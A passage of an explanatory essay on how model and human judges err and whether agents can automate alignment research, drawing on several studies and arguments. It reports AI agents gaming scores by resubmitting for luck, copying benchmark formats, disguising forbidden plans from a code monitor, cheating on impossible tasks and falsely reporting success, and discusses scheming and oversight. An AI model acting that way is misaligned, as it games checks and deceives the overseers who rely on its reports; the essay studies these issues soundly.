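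The false acceptance rates still show that people can accept far more wrong answers after a model has trained against a judge that can't check them, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Judges in a build-and-test loop therefore need enough information and time to check the work. A reviewer who approves a change without reading the code it depends on lacks the information to judge it, much like the reward models that weren't given the stories.

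Zhou found a similar effect in training with a model judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the ones it approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval rate didn't inflate.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model was allowed to reason, about 84% of its answers were right before training, and the gap after training was under nine percentage points. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a lenient judge can do less harm in a loop whose agent is usually right.

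### Written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria. It mainly reduces random error, because judges no longer have to guess what the developer means by a good error message. It can also correct a systematic error that someone has already noticed, for example by stating that extra length earns no credit.

The wording of the criteria affects how model judges score. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding concrete examples to experts' criteria brought a model judge closer to human judges, while having a model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15–20%. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A developer who measured only agreement between the judges would have wrongly concluded that the new rubrics were more accurate.

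A rubric doesn't stop a loop from exploiting the judge. Pan and colleagues gave the model judge and the human graders the same rubric, and the two sets of scores still diverged. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found in training experiments that models also exploited fixed rubrics. It proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria each time so that a model can't rely on a simple template.

Wahi tried to use a loop to improve a judge's rubric, but an early version of the loop replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it gave every piece of code a default rating of 3 out of 5. Those ratings happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the change. Over six later rounds, rewriting the rubric soon stopped helping, and only a fixed order for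 the judge's output brought a reliable gain. However, models had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 sets of code, so most of the experiment measured agreement with another model.

### Judges independent of the author

Using a judge other than the author model can remove systematic errors that only the author makes, and using several judges reduces random error. Both help less when the judges make the same mistakes.

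Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier research.

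In the best-of-16 example, such a correlation reduces the benefit of adding judges. If each of k judges has an error variance of 1, and any two judges' errors correlate at r, the average of their scores has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/k. Three judges would pick a message 1.53 standard deviations above the mean if their errors were independent. They would reach 1.46 if r = 0.2 and only 1.30 if r = 0.77, which is barely better than the 1.25 a single judge would reach. Even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 1.33 if r = 0.77.

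Zhou tested panels of three models from different families or of different sizes, which accepted work only if all three approved. On the programming problems, without training, the panel accepted 16% of wrong programs, while the author model alone accepted 44.5%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. After the mathematics training, a panel from three families accepted at least 55% of wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, its false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%.

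A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human experts on 75.3% of comparisons, while a vote of three models agreed with them on 69.2%, though the sample of 100 is too small to be sure of the difference. Using a different model to judge than the one that wrote the answer may remove less bias than it seems to. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some of models' apparent preference for their own answers is poor judgement on hard questions.

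Making the judge independent of the answer worked much better in Zhou's experiments. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.9% of wrong mathematics answers when told to recalculate, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming tasks, the same rule narrowed the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points but widened it slightly for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The rule also needs a definite answer to compare, and an error message doesn't have one. Before opening the agents' word processor, a reviewer could still list the features it needs, which might make a missing ruler easier to notice.

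### Comparing two versions

A judge can choose the better of two versions instead of scoring each one. This removes the systematic error of scoring everything too highly, and the random error of scoring generously or harshly depending on the day's mood. It doesn't remove the manager's preference for length, because the longer message still has an advantage in every pair.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that comparisons give little protection against such preferences. Their small judges were trained entirely on pairwise comparisons without random mistakes, and selection still exploited their errors. Comparisons can also add a systematic error. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early research found model judges favouring an answer because of its position. A developer can counter this by showing each pair in both orders.

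People's choices between texts may not be very stable either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared unfamiliar texts and the experimenter then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the score on the usual test, which measures how often the reward model picks the preferred text. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a learned judge is sound.

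### Splitting a judgement into parts

"Is this message helpful?" covers several questions, some of which are easy to check, such as whether the message explains that 2025 is not a leap year or shows a date in the right form. Narrow questions reduce random error because they leave less room for interpretation. They also reduce systematic error where a test can replace the judge, since impressive wording does not affect a program's word count.

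Models and humans can agree closely on narrow questions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with human ones on 664 individual criteria and found that they matched on 89.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, kappa was 0.44 for GPT-5's overall preferences. The tasks and models were different, so asking about individual criteria rather than overall preferences may explain only part of the difference.

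Model judges can still be systematically wrong about individual criteria. In the *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* experiment, they agreed with experts on 89–98% of the failures the experts found, but were stricter overall. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two types of model judge made largely the same mistakes, even in more capable versions.

A list of parts can also leave something out, and the agent will then neglect it, as Schillace's agents neglected the ruler. Wahi therefore keeps a model judge for questions that no fixed rule can settle, but lets a failed mechanical check override the judge's approval. In the office, a test that enforces a 40-word limit would stop the agent from exploiting the manager's liking for length. Someone would have to notice the problem first, for instance by having a few typists try the message every few rounds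 and counting how many enter a correct date. Those counts should stay out of the loop's score, like held-out tests.

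## Research by agents, scored by benchmarks or judged by experts

A team that revises an error message can count how many typists go on to enter a correct date. Some research can be measured this way too, for example by counting how often a language model lies in a set of test conversations. But researchers also have to decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach, and other people have to judge those decisions. In the summer of 2026, two groups published studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did research. In one study, the agents raised the score they were given to improve, but in the other, experts judged the agents' results and rejected them.

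### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether agents could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Each agent had to find a way of training a small language model to reduce a known fault in it. The training changed only the small model, not the model behind the agents.

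The table lists the ten faults and how much of the possible improvement the best method achieved on the agents' target benchmarks.

| Failure | What the small model does | Possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
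| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
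| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For each failure, four agents read earlier research and wrote a shared survey of methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked the code. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored it. The agent then posted the result for the others to read and began the next round with an empty memory and a file of notes, much as in Huntley's loop. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

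The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, it measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If a model was honest in 40% of the tests before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The program then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method leaves any benchmark no better than before, its score is zero.

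### Guards against a hollow score

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden for each failure, like the held-out tests of a program. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method ranked first on the visible ones beat the untrained model. The check was weaker for power seeking and privacy, where the hidden benchmark was another part of a visible one. Using several benchmarks mattered, because when agents worked to raise only one score, the improvement didn't carry over.

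The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always held in Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario, talks to the small model for up to five turns and grades its worst behaviour.

Chen and colleagues are only partly right that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a method works. Some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers, and Petri relies on one throughout, so part of the evidence comes from approximate judges.

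Another guard rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. It tested instruction-following with only 200 prompts, so it could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points or more. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. They may also have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

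A later search of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of these methods reached the top three for its failure, thanks to a lucky rerun. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so the count may omit cheating that the model doesn't detect.

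### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked in AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and the experimenters implemented and scored the ideas. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on each of these the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

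The agents had a large advantage because they saw their scores and could try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If both groups' scores followed the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four would average 1.0. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that the strongest alignment researchers may not have taken part.

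The comparison is more informative about cost. An agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $128, excluding training. The researchers' rate was $150 an hour, so eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so the agents didn't seem to need further direction once people had chosen the fault and built the benchmarks.

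In a separate experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model than their own. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model's Petri score reached 65%, close to the released version's 72%. The agents were trying to raise this score, so it is weaker evidence than scores on the hidden benchmarks. It also covers only the ten failures.

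### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

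One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model for tables, such as TabPFN, has learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, computing time for experiments and full internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers still failed, even though people fixed a fault in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

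| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the personas paper, the agent appeared to pick the main character traits by hand and gave little reason for its choice of training data. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "proof by example". Both reviewers found the writing almost impossible to understand, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

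The agents' first ideas were sensible, and the reviewers recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents dropped these ideas after small tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. If a small test detects a working approach only 30% of the time, an agent that relies on a single test will abandon 70% of its own working ideas, a very high false rejection rate (ρ1).

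### Criticism that led to no repair

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft over 15 rounds. Its reports mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits, so the lack of a good judge may not fully explain why the agents failed. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. The repair rate, α, was close to zero for the most important faults, so more rounds would have achieved little.

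Part of the trouble was that the AI reviewer listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in an outside reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. Both agents left more than half of their money for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to train better research agents. Their experiment can't establish this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

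A repeat of the TabPFN task used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made no new contribution, so the failure was not limited to one model or set of tools.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the study has no human comparison. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, or mixed human papers with the agents' work, as METR did with its pull requests. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, one rejected about half of the papers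 that the other accepted. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, with specific faults that the AI reviewer had also found, are hard to explain by noise or bias alone.

The same model did well in Chen's experiment and badly in Kirgis's, but the experiments differed in more than how the results were checked. Chen and colleagues had already defined the problem, built the benchmarks and limited each experiment to half an hour, and their agents received about 150 scores per failure. Kirgis's agents had to make all the research design choices themselves and received far less feedback. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the check by giving agents the same question with and without a benchmark.

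### How correct papers could support a wrong conclusion

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce alignment research that is convincing but wrong, even if none of them sabotages it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The plan produces a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

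Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't safely put a very powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Developers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about the new system. That judgement has no clear criteria, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy.

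People find some fuzzy tasks easy, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but on others their judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. If people make systematic errors when they judge research, agents trained on their approval will learn the same errors.

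Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find than a human researcher's. Training agents for approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more papers than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

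Even if every paper is correct, the overall assessment can be wrong, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers report tests for scheming that found no sign of it. Each would have had a 50% chance of missing a schemer, so if the papers are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is 1 in 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case none of them could have detected scheming. The probability is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

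In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and that human approval alone can't train them to do so.

### Checks that are unsafe to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, develops the point about failed deployments. Trying something and observing the result is usually the most informative check, but it can also be the most dangerous. A trial in patients shows whether a drug works, but it may kill them. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may mislead.

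For some tasks, developers can move gradually from safe checks to direct ones. They could reward an agent for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for the value of a whole company. The financial and legal risks grow at each stage, but a developer could survive several failures and learn from each. To check directly whether a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) is aligned, developers would have to build and release it. The safe alternative is to ask human evaluators whether the research looks good, but this is prone to the errors described above.

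The computer scientist Wei Dai compares alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Even if individual steps in capabilities research are hard to judge, the overall results eventually show up in objective measures such as revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. The final judgement on alignment, however, depends on fallible people. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove alignment's disadvantage. Dai thinks society would then need norms or laws to slow capabilities research.

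Alignment and capabilities research differ most clearly in the final outcome, and less clearly in individual projects. Chen and colleagues found ten alignment problems with usable scores, while one of the two papers that failed in Kirgis's study was about prediction from tables, not alignment. Both fields have difficulty with research that has no score, although capabilities researchers may find their mistakes more easily later.

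### The case for automating alignment research

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at doing so safely, though he considers failure quite possible. He sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which people test interpretations against new experiments or check the mathematics. The remainder is conceptual research, such as work on overall safety strategies, which people can check only by thinking and arguing before they have to decide.

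People have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much weaker one of judging philosophy or long-range forecasts. Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. This work also has some practical advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can look inside a language model and run many experiments at computer speed.

He proposes to automate this experimental work first, and then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, would then try to reach those results with the AI's help. If one method of supervision worked much better than others, it might also help people judge alignment research.

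Carlsmith also suggests studying how agents generalise. If training on easy problems makes an agent reliable on medium ones, which people can still check, it may also be reliable on hard ones. But an agent that has learned to satisfy its judges would answer differently from one that has learned the subject only on problems too hard for the judges to catch every mistake, where nobody could tell the two agents apart.

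Companies need to solve many of the same problems to automate medicine or business strategy, which Carlsmith finds encouraging. He accepts that the stakes are different. A company can try again after a failed attempt to improve capabilities, but it may not be able to after a flawed safety assessment.

Others think developers will have more chances to correct mistakes than this suggests. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that automated researchers will emerge through many small improvements to existing models, so safeguards can improve along with them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* likewise reports that progress has been more gradual than some people feared. But gradual progress only helps people correct the errors they notice, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about an error that passes unnoticed from one assessment to the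 next.

Leike also sees improvement in skills that are hard to check. He writes that since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's models have passed the brainstorming interview his team uses for researchers. He concedes that research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, might still hold progress back, and suggests training models on examples of it. Kirgis's results are consistent with both points, since a much newer Claude model produced good initial ideas but couldn't carry them through. Passing a brainstorming interview is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete a whole project.

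*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that AI can help with the many rounds of experiments that alignment needs, but that it "will not be a magic bullet", and that people can't just wait for AI to solve alignment while companies keep deploying it in more serious settings.

### Splitting the judgement, or arguing about it

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two agents argue for opposite answers before a human judge. If a conclusion rests on four claims, each of those on four more, and so on for five levels, there are 1,024 claims at the bottom. An agent arguing that the conclusion is false has to identify the faulty claim at each level, so the judge only has to check one claim at the end.

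Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Decomposition helps only if the parts are considerably easier to judge than the whole. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent parts and people judge each correctly 95% of the time, they will judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time.

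Combining the answers is also difficult. Debate works best when one false step would make the whole argument fail. All ten papers in the example could be correct, so there would be no false step to find. An agent could point out that the papers share a theory, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely the theory is to be false. An estimate of 1% would give a 0.3% probability of scheming, and an estimate of 30% would give 7%.

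In one small practical example, Kirgis's AI reviews found many of the right faults but didn't make clear which were fatal to the paper. People had little trouble telling which these were, because they knew the subject well.

Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He thinks a large team of average online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, even if somebody split up the task or had AIs debate it. But he points out that the first goal is only to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging a superintelligence's work.

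### Which premises researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues tested the claim that agents can do alignment research when they have good benchmarks, and their results support it for ten known faults, mostly in small models. They didn't test whether the improvements last through long periods of further training on other tasks. Undiscovered faults have no benchmarks, so agents have no score to improve for them.

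Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that agents produce misleading work. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people detected those cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent noticed every time.

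The argument depends on reviewers missing errors in research by more capable agents more often than they miss errors in research by people. Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that people can accept more wrong answers from a model after it is trained, but those answers concerned stories and short programs. A closer test would mix flawed papers by agents and by people, hide who wrote them, and count the flaws that reviewers miss in each group.

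Researchers have tested for shared errors mainly on questions with known answers, where different models often make the same mistakes. Chen's agents also tended to choose the same methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. Agents that share a method don't necessarily share an error, but any flaw in such a common method would affect nearly all the results. When a model judge rejected methods that weren't new enough, the winning method did much better in Petri's conversations on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so more variety didn't reliably help.

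No experiment can directly test the premise that a failed deployment would allow no second attempt. Its strength depends on how suddenly systems become more capable and how closely the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. Carlsmith's hope that experimental research will lead to reliable ways of judging conceptual research is also untested.

The two sides propose similar experiments on human oversight. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts work that experts can grade, then measuring how much each oversight method improves the non-experts' judgement. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with help from agents. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments for the same purpose. Somebody knows the right answer in each experiment, so researchers could measure how often a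 method accepts wrong work before anyone relies on that method for a safety assessment.
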